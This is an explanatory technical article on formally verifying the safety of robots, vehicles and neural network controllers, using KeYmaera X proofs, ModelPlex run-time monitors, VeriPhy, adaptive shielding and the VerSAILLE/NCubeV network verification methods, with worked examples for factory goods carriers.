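The human-written proof script for the passive-safety theorem is 12 lines long. KeYmaera X expanded it into 51,956 small steps and completed the proof in 268 seconds, spending 229 of them on real arithmetic. The script is short because people had already done the difficult work of writing the model, working out the distance condition, and finding the loop invariant and the differential invariants, which Mitsch and colleagues call the most important insight in all their proofs. The tool then split the program into cases, checked that the proposed invariants held, and filled in the remaining steps.

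A harder task can take much more human effort. In *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues spent several person-months proving that an off-road vehicle can reach a given point with a given heading. They first described the vehicle by its position and velocity, but the resulting formulas took hours just to simplify. The proof became manageable when they described the vehicle by the centres of its tightest left and right turns. Their first definition of a safe state was also too cautious in practice, so they relaxed it and revised the proofs.

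That work also had a problem that no theorem prover could have fixed. Its model let the vehicle change its steering instantly, which the real vehicle could not do, so the safety check derived from the model did not apply to it. The ground-robot model also allows sudden changes of arc, but this matters less because the argument about squares uses only the robot's speed and the length of its heading. A carrier that turns more slowly than commanded stays inside the same square. It might leave its commanded arc, though, so the alternative condition for tight turns does depend on accurate steering.

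### Sensor and actuator errors

The cart's proof failed when the sensor misjudged the distance to the wall by 5 cm. Mitsch and colleagues handle such errors by giving the controller a measured value that may differ from the true one by a fixed amount. The motion still follows the true value. The controller has to assume the worst true value that fits its measurement, which changes the distance condition as follows:

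| Error | Change to the condition | Example | Distance to accelerate at a measured 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | | 1.45 m |
| Robot's position, up to Δp | add Δp | 0.05 m | 1.50 m |
| Robot's speed, up to Δs | replace s by the measured speed plus Δs | 0.1 m/s | 1.60 m |
| Actuators, delivering at least a fraction Δa of the command | replace b by Δa·b | Δa = 0.8 | 1.74 m |

The actuator error has the largest effect in this example because weaker brakes also give the person more time to walk. The condition reduces b but leaves A unchanged, as if the robot accelerated with full grip and then had to brake on a slippery patch, such as an oil spill. With only half the braking force, the required distance is 2.63 m.

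Each kind of error has its own theorem, which assumes that the other measurements and commands are exact. Making all three changes at once gives just under 2 m for the values in the table, but a carrier with all three errors would need a proof of the combined model.

The modeller can handle an error in an obstacle's position by enlarging the obstacle by the possible error, without a new theorem. All these methods need a limit that the error never exceeds. A data sheet may state one for a wheel sensor. A limit estimated from measurements, such as a measured top speed for people, gives only a probability of safety. A limit on position error does not cover a camera system that fails to detect a person, because the controller receives no position to correct.

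### Proving that the robot can get anywhere

Like the cart theorem, the passive-safety theorem holds even for a robot that never moves. Liveness proofs use dL's angle brackets to show that a robot can also achieve a goal.

Mitsch and colleagues first consider a robot that drives along a straight, empty lane to a waypoint. They prove that it can enter a goal region of width 2Δg around the waypoint and that it never overshoots the region. For this, its approach speed V_g has to be low enough for the size of the region:

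`V_g·ε + V_g²/(2b) < 2Δg`

At 0.5 m/s, with the braking and control cycle used above, the left side is 11 cm, so a region 12 cm wide is sufficient. At 1 m/s, the region must be wider than 35 cm. The maximum acceleration A must also be positive here, whereas the safety proof allowed it to be zero.

The liveness proof uses a loop variant, a measure of how many more cycles the robot needs to reach its goal, because an invariant can only show that something stays true, not that the robot gets closer. If driving at the current speed for n cycles would take the robot into the goal region, the proof shows that the robot can complete one cycle and then need only n − 1 more.

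People and vehicles make liveness much harder to prove because they can always block the robot's way. The second theorem covers a robot and one obstacle whose straight paths cross. Mitsch and colleagues assume that the obstacle always moves forward at or above some minimum speed, so it eventually clears the crossing. The robot can wait for it to pass and then accelerate. The proof script for this theorem has 234 lines, compared with 12 for passive safety.

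Both theorems show that the robot can reach its goal if it makes the right choices. A learned controller might make other choices and wait forever. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also proved versions with a deadline, in which the controller has less freedom and every run must reach the goal in time. For a robot at rest 10 m from the goal region, with an approach speed of 0.5 m/s, the deadline must be more than 20.85 s away. Driving at the approach speed takes 20 s, and the rest covers speeding up, stopping and one control cycle.

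Kopylov and colleagues instead prove that in every safe state of their model, either the vehicle has reached its waypoint or some steering command will keep it safe for some further time. This is useful for learned controllers because a filter that blocks unsafe commands will always have a safe one available until the vehicle reaches its waypoint.

In a factory, the assumptions behind the crossing theorem are harder to justify than those behind the safety theorem. The safety theorem assumes that people stay below a maximum speed. The crossing theorem assumes that the other party never stops on the way, and something as ordinary as two workers talking in an aisle violates that assumption. The carrier remains passively safe while it waits for them, but the proof no longer shows that it will complete its delivery.

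### Trusting the proof tool

A bug in KeYmaera X could let it accept a false theorem. Its designers limit this risk by making every proof pass through a small core. The scripts and search procedures outside the core may fail to find a proof, but they cannot declare a theorem proved on their own. *Formally verified differential dynamic logic* (Bohrer, Rahli and colleagues, 2017) puts the core at about 1,700 lines of code, compared with about 100,000 for the part of SpaceEx, another verification tool for hybrid systems, that has to be correct for its results to be reliable.

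Even a small core can prove false statements if the logic it implements is flawed. Bohrer and colleagues therefore proved that the rules of dL never lead from true statements to false ones, and checked the proof in two other proof assistants, Isabelle and Coq. The two versions were largely independent, so a mistake would have to go unnoticed in both.

The work exposed one bug in KeYmaera X's rule for renaming variables. The rule could turn the true statement `[x := x'] x = x'` into the false statement `[y := x'] y = y'`. In the first, x takes the value of x', so the two are equal. The second gives y the value of x' but compares it with y', which may be different. The developers corrected the rule, and no existing KeYmaera X code had relied on the faulty version. According to Bohrer and colleagues, renaming had been the only part of the core without a mathematical proof, which suggests that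 the earlier proofs on paper had been effective.

Their result covers the logic and experimental proof checkers built inside Isabelle and Coq, but not every line of the core that KeYmaera X runs. A separate, verified checker later narrowed this gap. On the project page *KeYmaera X Verification*, Bohrer reports that KeYmaera X proofs can be exported to this checker, which has successfully checked safety proofs of whole systems.

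Real arithmetic was the largest gap in the 2017 work. The checkers in Isabelle and Coq had no explicit support for it, and KeYmaera X relies on external solvers for it. It took about 85% of the computing time for the passive-safety theorem. Mitsch and colleagues also proved all their theorems in KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, which gives some reassurance. The theorem that tracks any number of obstacles individually has only the KeYmaera proof, because KeYmaera X did not yet support the extended logic it needs.

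The tool also cannot catch errors in numbers that people later calculate from a theorem. In an appendix, Mitsch and colleagues list example distances for passive safety. For a robot and an obstacle that both move at 1 m/s, with acceleration and braking of 1 m/s² and a control cycle of 0.05 s, the table gives 0.61 m. This is the figure from their table for stationary obstacles, whereas the proved condition gives 1.70 m. An engineer who used the table to configure a carrier would set the safety distance more than a metre too short.

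## Checking a learned controller's commands at run time

The passive-safety theorem applies to a learned controller only while its commands stay inside the theorem's control envelope. A small program can check each command just before it reaches the motors and let it through if it is inside the envelope. Otherwise, a fallback controller takes over, usually by braking. This requires no proof about the network itself, so the network can be any size.

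*A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) traces this arrangement to the 1998 Simplex architecture, in which a trusted monitor switches between an untrusted controller and a trusted fallback. The robot's safety then depends on the monitor, and an engineer who writes it by hand can make mistakes.

### From envelope to formula

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, describe a method of the same name that derives the check from the proved model and proves that the check is correct. The result is a controller monitor, a formula that compares the state before the controller ran with the state the controller wants to produce. A plus sign marks the new values, so v is the cart's old velocity and v⁺ is the velocity the network has just chosen. For the cart in front of the wall, the derivation has five steps:

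1. A command complies with the model if some run of the cart's hybrid program leads from the old values to the new ones.
2. In dL, angle brackets express this condition: `⟨(control ; motion)*⟩ (p = p⁺ ∧ v = v⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)`.
3. The monitor runs in every control cycle, so it only has to consider one round. ModelPlex therefore removes the loop.
4. The check has to happen before the cart moves, so ModelPlex also removes the motion. It keeps the condition under which motion may begin, t ≤ T. This leaves `⟨control⟩ (p = p⁺ ∧ v = v⁺ ∧ t = t⁺ ∧ t ≤ T)`.
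5. KeYmaera X works through the control program one statement at a time until only arithmetic remains: `p⁺ = p ∧ p + T·v⁺ > 0 ∧ t⁺ = 0`.

Each simplification produces a condition at least as strict as the one before, so the final formula may reject a harmless command but never accepts one that violates the envelope.

Suppose the cart is 0.5 m from the wall, the control cycle is 0.1 s and the network outputs a command of 6 m/s towards the wall. The monitor calculates 0.5 + 0.1·(−6) = −0.1 and rejects the command because the result is not positive. A command of 4.9 m/s gives 0.01 and passes. The other two parts of the formula require the controller to leave the measured distance unchanged and to restart the clock.

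If the envelope offers a choice, the monitor contains an "or". Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, use a robot in a corridor that may drive at any speed up to V when its distance d to the nearest obstacle is at least T·V, and may always stop. Apart from some bookkeeping, its monitor is

`(d ≥ T·V ∧ 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) ∨ v⁺ = 0`

With V = 1 m/s, T = 0.1 s and an obstacle 8 cm away, this formula rejects a speed of 0.5 m/s, although the robot would cover only 5 cm before its next decision. The cart's monitor would allow that speed. A monitor allows only the commands that fit the envelope it is derived from, so an engineer who simplifies the envelope to make the proof easier also makes the robot slower.

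Evaluating such a formula takes a few multiplications and comparisons. The formula does not include the network, so the check takes the same amount of computation whether the network has sixteen neurons or billions of parameters.

### After a rejected command

Suppose the mobile robot from the passive-safety proof is driving at 1 m/s with a worker 1.40 m away. Its network gives accelerating a preference of 60%, holding its speed 30% and braking 10%. Accelerating requires a distance of 1.45 m, so the monitor rejects it. Holding its speed requires only 1.31 m.

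VeriPhy, the toolchain that Bohrer and colleagues built around ModelPlex, replaces a rejected command with the fallback, full braking, which slows the robot to 0.8 m/s by its next decision. Justified speculative control, which Prebet and colleagues compare with VeriPhy, instead picks the allowed action that the network ranks highest, so the robot holds its speed. If the worker is walking straight at the robot, the gap shrinks to 1.14 m one cycle later. Holding speed then fails the check, and the robot has to brake.

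Both methods keep the robot inside the envelope. Replacing the command suits conventional software, which usually returns a single action. A network often ranks several actions, and discarding the whole ranking because the top choice is unsafe wastes information. In the highway tests by Prebet and colleagues, the car did not crash in braking traffic under either method, but it held its speed in 6.3% of time steps under justified speculative control and in none under VeriPhy.

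Justified speculative control can also run during training, so the network tries only allowed actions. This matters when the network is trained on a physical robot, where a failed experiment could damage equipment or injure someone.

### What the check depends on

The learned controller still has to return each command in time, because the distances in the formula are based on the next decision coming within T seconds. VeriPhy's control loop runs the check after the external controller finishes, so a network that hangs also delays the fallback. A robot needs a separate timer that applies the brakes if no command arrives in time.

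The network's output must also have the form the monitor requires. The highway network produces three numbers, and other software turns the largest into an instruction to brake, hold speed or accelerate. The guarantee assumes that this software gives each instruction the same meaning as the model does. That assumption failed for the highway agents whose "brake" command could make the car accelerate.

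The network and the monitor may share a computer. Bohrer and colleagues assume that the untrusted controller cannot write to the monitor's memory. If it could, a programming error in the network's software might overwrite the measured distance or the monitor itself.

The monitor also relies on its sensor measurements, so it protects only against the sensor errors that the model allows for. It gives no protection when the sensors fail to detect a person.

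### Checking the world against the model

A controller monitor cannot detect weak brakes, a slippery floor or an obstacle that moves faster than the model allows. To detect these problems, ModelPlex derives another check, which VeriPhy calls a plant monitor. It tests whether the change between successive sensor readings is possible under the model.

The test needs some tolerance. If the corridor robot is 2 m from an obstacle and drives towards it at 0.5 m/s, the equation of motion predicts a distance of 1.95 m after 0.1 s. A real sensor might read 1.951 m, which would fail an exact test. Bohrer and colleagues therefore test only whether the measured motion is consistent with the top speed V. At V = 1 m/s, any reading between 1.90 m and 2.00 m passes. If the obstacle is a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the reading is 1.79 m and the check fails, because the corridor model assumes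 that obstacles stand still.

If a check fails, the proof no longer applies to what is happening. Mitsch and Platzer show that a fallback can still guarantee safety if the real system's deviation from the model has a known limit. Without such a limit, the robot can detect the deviation at its next sensor reading and react as early as possible, but Mitsch and Platzer describe this as best-effort mitigation.

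For example, a robot might be moving at 1 m/s on an oily floor where it can brake at only 1 m/s², although its model assumes 2 m/s². A worker is walking towards it, and the gap has reached 1.05 m, the smallest that the invariant allows at this speed. The robot brakes, and one cycle later the plant monitor detects that its speed has fallen by only 0.1 m/s instead of 0.2 m/s. Detecting this doesn't help, because the robot is already braking as hard as it can. It reaches the worker 0.44 s after it starts braking, still moving at 0.56 m/s. To guarantee safety on that floor, the model would have had to assume half the braking force from the beginning.

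VeriPhy brakes when the plant monitor detects behaviour that does not fit the model. Justified speculative control instead stops checking commands and lets the network take any action, because there is no particular reason to trust an envelope derived from a false model, and the network may have learned something better. That could make sense for an aircraft, which cannot stop in mid-air. A goods carrier can nearly always stop, so braking seems safer than following an unchecked command from the network.

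A strict model check can also make the protection useless. Prebet and colleagues found that their simulator deviated from the model so often that the check would have switched off justified speculative control in most states. They replaced it with a looser test of whether the current state satisfied the invariant. This kept the filter working but missed deviations that a full check would have reported.

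### A proof chain down to machine code

The corridor robot drove slowly in a straight line and set its speed directly. In a 2019 study, Bohrer and colleagues applied VeriPhy to a simulated car that accelerates and follows curves.

A planner supplies waypoints joined by lines and arcs, with a permitted range of speeds at each one. Their proof shows that the car stays within a band around its path and is within the speed range whenever it is at a waypoint. The theorem does not cover obstacles, so whether the car collides with anything depends on the planner. On a factory floor, this would suit a fenced lane, but it would not rule out the car hitting a worker who stepped into the band.

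Leaving out obstacles made it possible to prove that the car can make progress. If the car is moving and its waypoint lies ahead, some sequence of allowed accelerations brings it there at a permitted speed. The safety proof required 279 human interactions in KeYmaera X, and the progress proof required 589.

VeriPhy then carries the safety result down to the program that the computer runs:

1. ModelPlex derives the monitors, and KeYmaera X proves that a control loop containing them and the fallback is safe.
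2. A computer cannot store most real numbers exactly, so the program calculates with intervals that contain the true value. A proof in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL shows that this is sound. If an interval is too wide to settle a test, the program can use the fallback.
3. CakeML, a compiler with its own correctness proof in another proof assistant, HOL4, translates the program into machine code.

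People must still trust some parts of this chain. Bohrer and colleagues list the cores of the two proof assistants (about 12,000 lines in total), the translation of definitions from one to the other, a hand-written parser, and the solvers for real arithmetic.

The tests compared conventional steering controllers and amateur human drivers on three courses in AirSim, a driving simulator. None of the controllers was a neural network, but the monitor treats every controller as untrusted. The tolerance around the path was 1 m. The table shows results for the human drivers and for the slowest of three controllers that steer in proportion to their error.

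| Course | Driver | Average speed | Controller monitor failures | Plant monitor failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium turns | Controller | 6.32 m/s | 0.1% | 8.23% |
| Medium turns | Human | 9.92 m/s | 1.14% | 41.3% |
| Tight turns | Controller | 3.95 m/s | 1.0% | 3.95% |
| Tight turns | Human | 9.66 m/s | 3.61% | 21.1% |
| Wide, fast curves | Controller | 29.5 m/s | 0.2% | 66% |
| Wide, fast curves | Human | 28.9 m/s | 0.29% | 48% |

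No run violated the safety condition, but a cruder controller that switched between hard left and hard right could not complete the fast course. Bohrer and colleagues conclude that the formal guarantees apply most of the time. For the controller in the table, this is true on the two slower courses. On the fast one, the car's motion fitted the model in only about a third of the checks, so the evidence for safety there comes mostly from the test runs rather than the proof. The guarantees also assume perfect sensing, and the car was tested only in simulation.

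### Tightening the limits from data

A cautious model keeps the proof valid but can make a robot needlessly slow. If the designer knows only that the brakes deliver at least half the commanded force, the robot needs 2.63 m of clearance to accelerate when it is moving at 1 m/s, even if its brakes work perfectly.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, let the robot replace such assumptions with measurements. One of their examples is a train whose actual acceleration is θ·u + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown constants. The controller knows a lower and an upper limit on θ and an upper limit on φ. If it commands maximum braking B, the train slows at a rate of at least

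`(lower limit on θ)·B − (upper limit on φ)`

The safety proof keeps all three limits as symbols, so it holds for any correct values. As measurements tighten the limits, the guaranteed braking increases and the envelope allows more commands. For the carrier, learning that the brakes deliver at least 80% of the commanded force would shorten the distance from 2.63 m to 1.74 m without a new proof.

Measurements are noisy, so a limit based on them holds only with a certain probability. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s², and the designer accepts a one-in-a-million chance that the limit is wrong. A limit based on a single measurement then needs a margin of 0.95 m/s², while one based on the average of 25 independent measurements needs only 0.19 m/s².

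Every new limit adds to the chance of error. The designer therefore sets a safety budget, the total probability of failure that they will tolerate, and each statistical update uses part of it. Once the budget is used up, these updates can no longer tighten the limits, but the robot can keep driving with the limits it has. If the assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees that the whole run is safe with a probability of at least one minus the budget. If the robot gets a new budget for each trip, the budgets add up. At one in ten million per trip and 1,000 trips a day, the upper bound on the probability of failure reaches 2.5% after 250 working days.

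A learned component may decide when to use the budget and how to weight the measurements. It must make these choices without seeing the measured values, because it could otherwise take ten readings and keep only the most favourable. For a similar reason, the system does not reuse a measurement in a later control cycle.

The theorem requires strong assumptions. The designer has to know how the sensor noise is distributed, and the real dynamics must match the model for some value of the unknowns. In the train example, those unknowns are constants. Under that assumption, the theorem does not cover a carrier that measures its brakes on a dry floor and then drives through a puddle. Further measurements would not correct the error, because the limits on the unknowns can only tighten until the robot starts again with fresh ones. Feng and colleagues' method can handle an unknown that varies with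 position, such as the slope of a track, if the designer knows how quickly it can change. The limit then loosens as the train moves away from where it took the measurement.

### A supervisor for a welding cell

All these methods check motion commands. A factory cell also needs decisions on when to stop welding, slow the arm and resume work. In *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots*, Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020) generated a supervisor for such decisions. Their example is a cell at a British company in which an operator works with a robot arm and a spot welder. In the existing cell, a range finder and a light barrier trigger an emergency stop if someone comes too close while the machines are active.

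The generated supervisor has more options. It can stop the welder, tell the operator to leave, or switch the arm to speed and separation monitoring, power and force limiting, or a monitored standstill. It can also return the cell to normal work once the hazard has passed. Its list of hazards includes welding sparks, which a collision-freedom proof would not cover.

Gleirscher and Calinescu modelled the cell as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to outcomes with given probabilities. In their example, the range finder fails to detect 5% of entries, and an undetected person close to the active welder has a 20% chance of an accident. On those figures, about one approach in 100 is both undetected and harmful. They then used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to search for the policy that scored best on criteria such as productivity, risk reduction and nuisance to the operator.

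They built seven versions of the model, adding one hazard or accident type at a time. The largest had 21,965 states. When they optimised for effective use of the supervisor, the probability of avoiding an accident was 100% from every hazardous state in six versions and at least 95% in the seventh. When they optimised for productivity, four versions had at least one hazardous state from which an accident was certain.

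The 100% figure means something different from a dL theorem. It assumes the supervisor has already sensed the hazard, so it excludes the range finder's 5% failure rate. It also holds only for the operator and machine choices included in the optimised policy, whereas the passive-safety theorem allows a person to move in any direction at any speed up to V. The welding-cell model divides the floor into a few zones, such as "in cell" and "at welding spot", and does not calculate braking distances.

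The probabilities were best guesses, because Gleirscher and Calinescu had no data from an industrial application. They had not yet turned the policy into a program or run it in the cell. The method is useful for comparing supervisors and finding hazards that a design handles badly, but the resulting accident probability is no more reliable than the guesses used to calculate it.

### Slow or stuck robots

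One objection to constant supervision is that it will make the robot brake unnecessarily. Feng and colleagues tested this in simulation by training agents without a filter, with an adaptive filter and with a filter whose limits stayed fixed. The scores in the table are the average total reward in testing, on a scale that differs between tasks. The last column gives the average number of crashes during training without a filter.

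| Task | Score, no filter | Score, adaptive filter | Score, fixed filter | Training crashes, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 110.7 |
| Train on varied tracks, irregular slopes | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 102.7 |
| Train on varied tracks, smoother slopes | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94.3 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 325.7 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987.0 |

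Neither filter allowed a crash in training or testing. The fixed filter lowered the score considerably in every task, so the objection holds for filters built on cautious models. Most of that loss disappeared when the filter could learn from measurements. Running the filter never added more than 15% to training time.

In the highway study, where the model's limits were fixed, justified speculative control matched the best reward in both standard and braking traffic. The performance lost to checking therefore depends on how far the model's worst case is from ordinary conditions. A carrier that must always allow for a worker approaching at 1.6 m/s will lose time in a busy aisle, whichever program checks its commands.

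A robot can also get stuck. If the network keeps commanding it to drive forward and the monitor keeps rejecting the command, the fallback holds the robot still indefinitely. Using the network's highest-ranked allowed action instead helps if that action lets the robot continue its task.

The bridge task shows how a filter can cause this problem by itself. The robot has to cross a river in the dark without knowing where the bridge is. The fixed filter cannot take in new information, so it treats the whole river as forbidden, and the robot never learned to cross. With the adaptive filter, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge, after which the filter let it cross.

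## Proving properties of the neural network itself

A run-time check lets the network propose unsafe commands and catches them one at a time. If an engineer can prove before deployment that the network never proposes one, the robot needs no controller monitor and no fallback for rejected commands. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, describe a method for this called VerSAILLE. It starts from a control envelope that someone has already proved safe in dL and uses two formulas: the invariant from the safety proof, and the controller monitor that ModelPlex derives from the envelope. The network has to satisfy

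`invariant → controller monitor`

In words: for every state inside the invariant, the command that the network computes for that state must pass the monitor. If this holds, the robot with the network in control has the same guarantee as the envelope, for unlimited time. The argument is an induction over control cycles:

1. The robot starts in a state that satisfies the invariant.
2. The network's command for that state passes the monitor, so the envelope could have chosen the same command.
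3. The envelope's safety proof shows that the invariant still holds at the end of the cycle, whichever allowed command the controller picked.
4. The next cycle therefore also begins in a state for which the network's command passes.

The network may output anything in states outside the invariant, such as one where the cart is already inside the wall, because the robot never reaches those states.

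To make the argument rigorous, Teuber and colleagues describe the network as a hybrid program that behaves exactly like it, and prove that every run of this program is also a run of the envelope. They don't have to analyze the network's weights in KeYmaera X, because a separate neural network verifier searches for a state inside the invariant where the network's command fails the monitor. The search covers all states in the invariant, including the infinitely many between any two test points, so if a sound verifier reports that no such state exists, the condition is proved.

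### A network small enough to check by hand

Take the cart in front of a wall again. Its invariant is p > 0, and its monitor requires that holding the chosen velocity for a full control cycle T leaves the cart short of the wall. Suppose a trained network sets the approach speed to

`speed = ReLU(3p) − ReLU(3p − 1.5)`

ReLU is the most common building block of such networks. A ReLU unit is on when its input is positive, which it passes on unchanged, and off when its input is negative, which it turns into zero. The network has two ReLU units, so there are four combinations of on and off, but only two occur when p is positive. Up to 0.5 m from the wall, the first unit is on and the second is off, so the speed is 3p. Beyond 0.5 m both are on, and the speed is 3p − (3p − 1.5) = 1.5 m/s. The cart therefore approaches at a constant speed and slows down over the last half metre, which looks sensible.

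The condition to check is that p − T·speed is positive for every positive p:

| Distance p | Speed | Distance left after 0.2 s | Distance left after 0.4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.5 m | 3p | p − 0.6p = 0.4p | p − 1.2p = −0.2p |
| over 0.5 m | 1.5 m/s | p − 0.3 | p − 0.6 |

With a cycle of 0.2 s, both rows are positive everywhere, so the network never drives the cart into the wall. A cart that starts 0.5 m from the wall moves to 0.2 m, then 0.08 m, then 0.032 m. With a cycle of 0.4 s, every p up to 0.6 m is a counterexample. A cart that starts further away also crashes, because it moves 0.6 m closer each cycle until it is within that range, and the next cycle takes it into the wall. The threshold between safe and unsafe is a cycle of one third of a second.

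A safety claim cannot be about the network alone, because the same weights can succeed or fail depending on how often the network updates its command. Faster updates are not always better. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition problem in which a network has to swing a pendulum into a given range of angles within half a second. Three verification tools modelled the network as updating its command every 0.05 s and proved that it succeeds. A fourth assumed that the network reacts continuously, in which case it misses the target.

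### Checking the network alone, or for a limited time

Most neural network verifiers analyse a network in isolation. They can prove, for instance, that the cart's network never outputs a speed above 1.5 m/s, or that a small change in the measured distance causes only a small change in speed. Both properties hold whether the cycle is 0.2 s or 0.4 s, so they can't be used to distinguish the safe cart from the unsafe one. VerSAILLE also uses a verifier of this type, but the query it passes to the verifier already includes the cycle time and the result of the dL proof.

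Other tools analyse the network and the machine together. They start with a set of possible states and calculate the states the robot can reach, one control cycle at a time. If none of these states touches an obstacle, the robot is safe for the period analysed. These tools work directly from the equations of motion, so they need no invariant or manual proof. They can also prove that a robot reaches its goal by a deadline, which VerSAILLE does not do.

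A computer usually has to enclose the reachable set in a simpler, larger shape, which introduces error. Suppose the cart, with its safe 0.2 s cycle, starts between 0.4 m and 0.5 m from the wall, so its speed is between 1.2 m/s and 1.5 m/s. A crude tool that stores distance and speed as two separate ranges has to allow for a cart that starts at 0.4 m and moves at 1.5 m/s. After one cycle, its range for the distance is 0.10 m to 0.26 m. After two cycles, the range is −0.056 m to 0.20 m, which includes a collision, although the real cart is between 0.064 m and 0.08 m from the wall. Better tools track how speed depends on distance, which greatly reduces the error, but the remaining error can still build up from cycle to cycle.

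This is why the problems in the competition that Sasaki and colleagues report have short time horizons and mostly small sets of starting states. In the cruise-control problem, a car follows another that suddenly slows down. The starting speeds of the two cars are each known to within 0.2 m/s, and the car behind has to keep a safe distance for five seconds. All four tools verified this in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds, but the result does not cover what happens after the first five seconds of driving.

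Teuber and colleagues compared the two approaches on their own cruise-control network. They gave tools from the competition's 2022 edition 0.009% of the states that VerSAILLE covered. Only one tool could show that the car was safe, and only for 0.1 s. The comparison is a little unfair to these tools, because VerSAILLE needs people to find an invariant and prove the envelope first. They only have to do this once, though, and can reuse the result whenever the network is retrained.

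### Splitting curved conditions into straight ones

In the hand-worked example, every condition was linear in p. A real robot's braking distance grows with the square of its speed, so its invariant and monitor contain nonlinear conditions, which most network verifiers cannot handle. These verifiers are also built for a simple list of requirements, but a monitor may contain many nested "and"s and "or"s. The formulas for the aircraft networks described below contained up to 112 different comparisons.

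Teuber and colleagues therefore developed Mosaic, a procedure that turns such a question into many simple ones, and built it into a tool called NCubeV. Suppose the cart can brake at 1 m/s² and drives at up to 2 m/s, so that it needs a distance of more than s²/2 at speed s. Mosaic works in four steps:

1. It encloses each curve between straight lines. For speeds up to 2 m/s, s²/2 is never more than s and never less than s − 0.5. A distance greater than s is therefore certainly sufficient, and one below s − 0.5 certainly is not. Splitting the speed range at 1 m/s and using a separate upper line for each half cuts the largest error of that line from 0.5 m to 0.125 m.
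2. It divides the possible inputs into pieces that don't overlap, and collects all the unsafe outputs for each piece into one question. The verifier then never has to analyse the same inputs twice. For the aircraft networks, simply expanding the formula could have produced up to 39 trillion questions, and Mosaic produced about 19,000.
3. An existing linear verifier analyses the network on each piece and returns the regions where the network may break the simplified condition. Within such a region every ReLU unit stays on or stays off, so the whole network reduces to one linear formula, as it did in each row of the cart's table.
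4. An exact solver checks that linear formula against the original curved condition. This removes the false alarms that the straight lines caused. The solver only has to deal with the network's inputs, of which there are few, and never with all its neurons.

The last step removes only false alarms, so the method is complete. Given enough time, it finds every violation or proves that there are none.

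The cruise-control networks show how a full list of violations can guide retraining. They had 128 and 256 ReLU units, and NCubeV needed between 47 and 300 seconds for each analysis. The larger network gave unsafe commands for about 3% of its inputs, and some of these led to crashes in simulation. Teuber and colleagues trained it further, starting about 13% of the practice runs in the regions that NCubeV had found. After two rounds of this, the tool certified the network everywhere except where the distance was below 0.08 m and the relative speed was low. The proof then covers nearly all states, and a run-time check can trigger emergency braking in the rest. However, the model behind this result is simpler than a factory aisle because it assumes that the car in front drives at constant speed.

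### Aircraft-avoidance networks

The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues verified advise pilots how to avoid near mid-air collisions, for example by climbing or not descending. Two aircraft have a near mid-air collision when they come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Each network has six layers of 45 ReLU units, 270 in total. Other researchers had already proved a control envelope for this task in dL, and VerSAILLE could reuse it.

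The analysis covered an intruder in level flight, height differences of up to 8,000 feet, and between 6 and 40 seconds until the aircraft meet. The right advice depends on the previous advice, which gives eight cases:

| Previous advice | Result | Time for the full analysis | Unsafe regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | none |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | none |
| Six cases with advice to climb or descend | all unsafe | 3.7 to 5.5 h | 5,259 to 49,428 per case |

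In one of the unsafe encounters, the network advised the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then advised a descent at the same rate. The aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later. Different advice could have prevented this, since the encounter began inside the invariant.

A flight in one of the two safe cases can still pass into an unsafe one, because the advice changes during an encounter. The analysis also left out the networks' "clear of conflict" message, as the earlier dL work had done. In a less thorough search of encounters with a climbing or descending intruder, Teuber and colleagues found violations even after "do not climb" and "do not descend".

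The proof for the "do not climb" case would have failed without Mosaic's last step, an exact solver. Straight-line approximations alone produced apparent violations, which the solver showed to be false alarms. An incomplete tool could have left a safe network uncertified, and the engineers would not have known whether the network or the tool was at fault.

### The highway car, from proof to crash

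The highway study by Prebet and colleagues is the complete case closest to a factory vehicle with learned components. It includes a dL model, a proof, trained networks, run-time protection and verification of the networks themselves. In the study, a car keeps to one lane and must not hit the car ahead. The task came from a published challenge that supplied a written specification and a simulator.

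The invariant compares the places where the two vehicles would come to rest. Two goods carriers in an aisle follow the same formulas. Suppose both drive at 2 m/s, the one behind can count on braking at 1 m/s², and the one in front may brake at up to 2 m/s². The carrier behind needs 2 m to stop and the one in front needs 1 m, so the gap between them has to be more than 1 m. The network chooses between three actions by giving each a score. With a control cycle of 0.1 s and an acceleration of 1 m/s², the monitor works out as follows:

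| Action with the highest score | Gap required |
|---|---|
| Brake | more than 1 m, which the invariant already ensures |
| Hold speed | more than 1.20 m |
| Accelerate | more than 1.41 m |

If the gap is 1.3 m and the network prefers to accelerate, the verifier has found a violation.

KeYmaera X proved the safety theorem for the car behind in about 15 seconds, after a separate 21-second proof about the cars' motion. The condition that VerSAILLE produces includes accelerations and clock readings, which the network neither receives nor sets. Prebet and colleagues assumed that the surrounding software handles these correctly, and reduced the condition to the cars' positions and speeds and the network's three scores. The longest proof script, at 326 lines, proves that the short version is equivalent to the full one under that assumption.

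NCubeV analysed the first network, which was trained in standard traffic, for 3.6 hours and found 14,917 regions of inputs where the network broke the condition. Simulations started in these regions produced 538 crashes in standard traffic and 3,593 when the car in front made an emergency stop. Braking would have prevented all the crashes in standard traffic.

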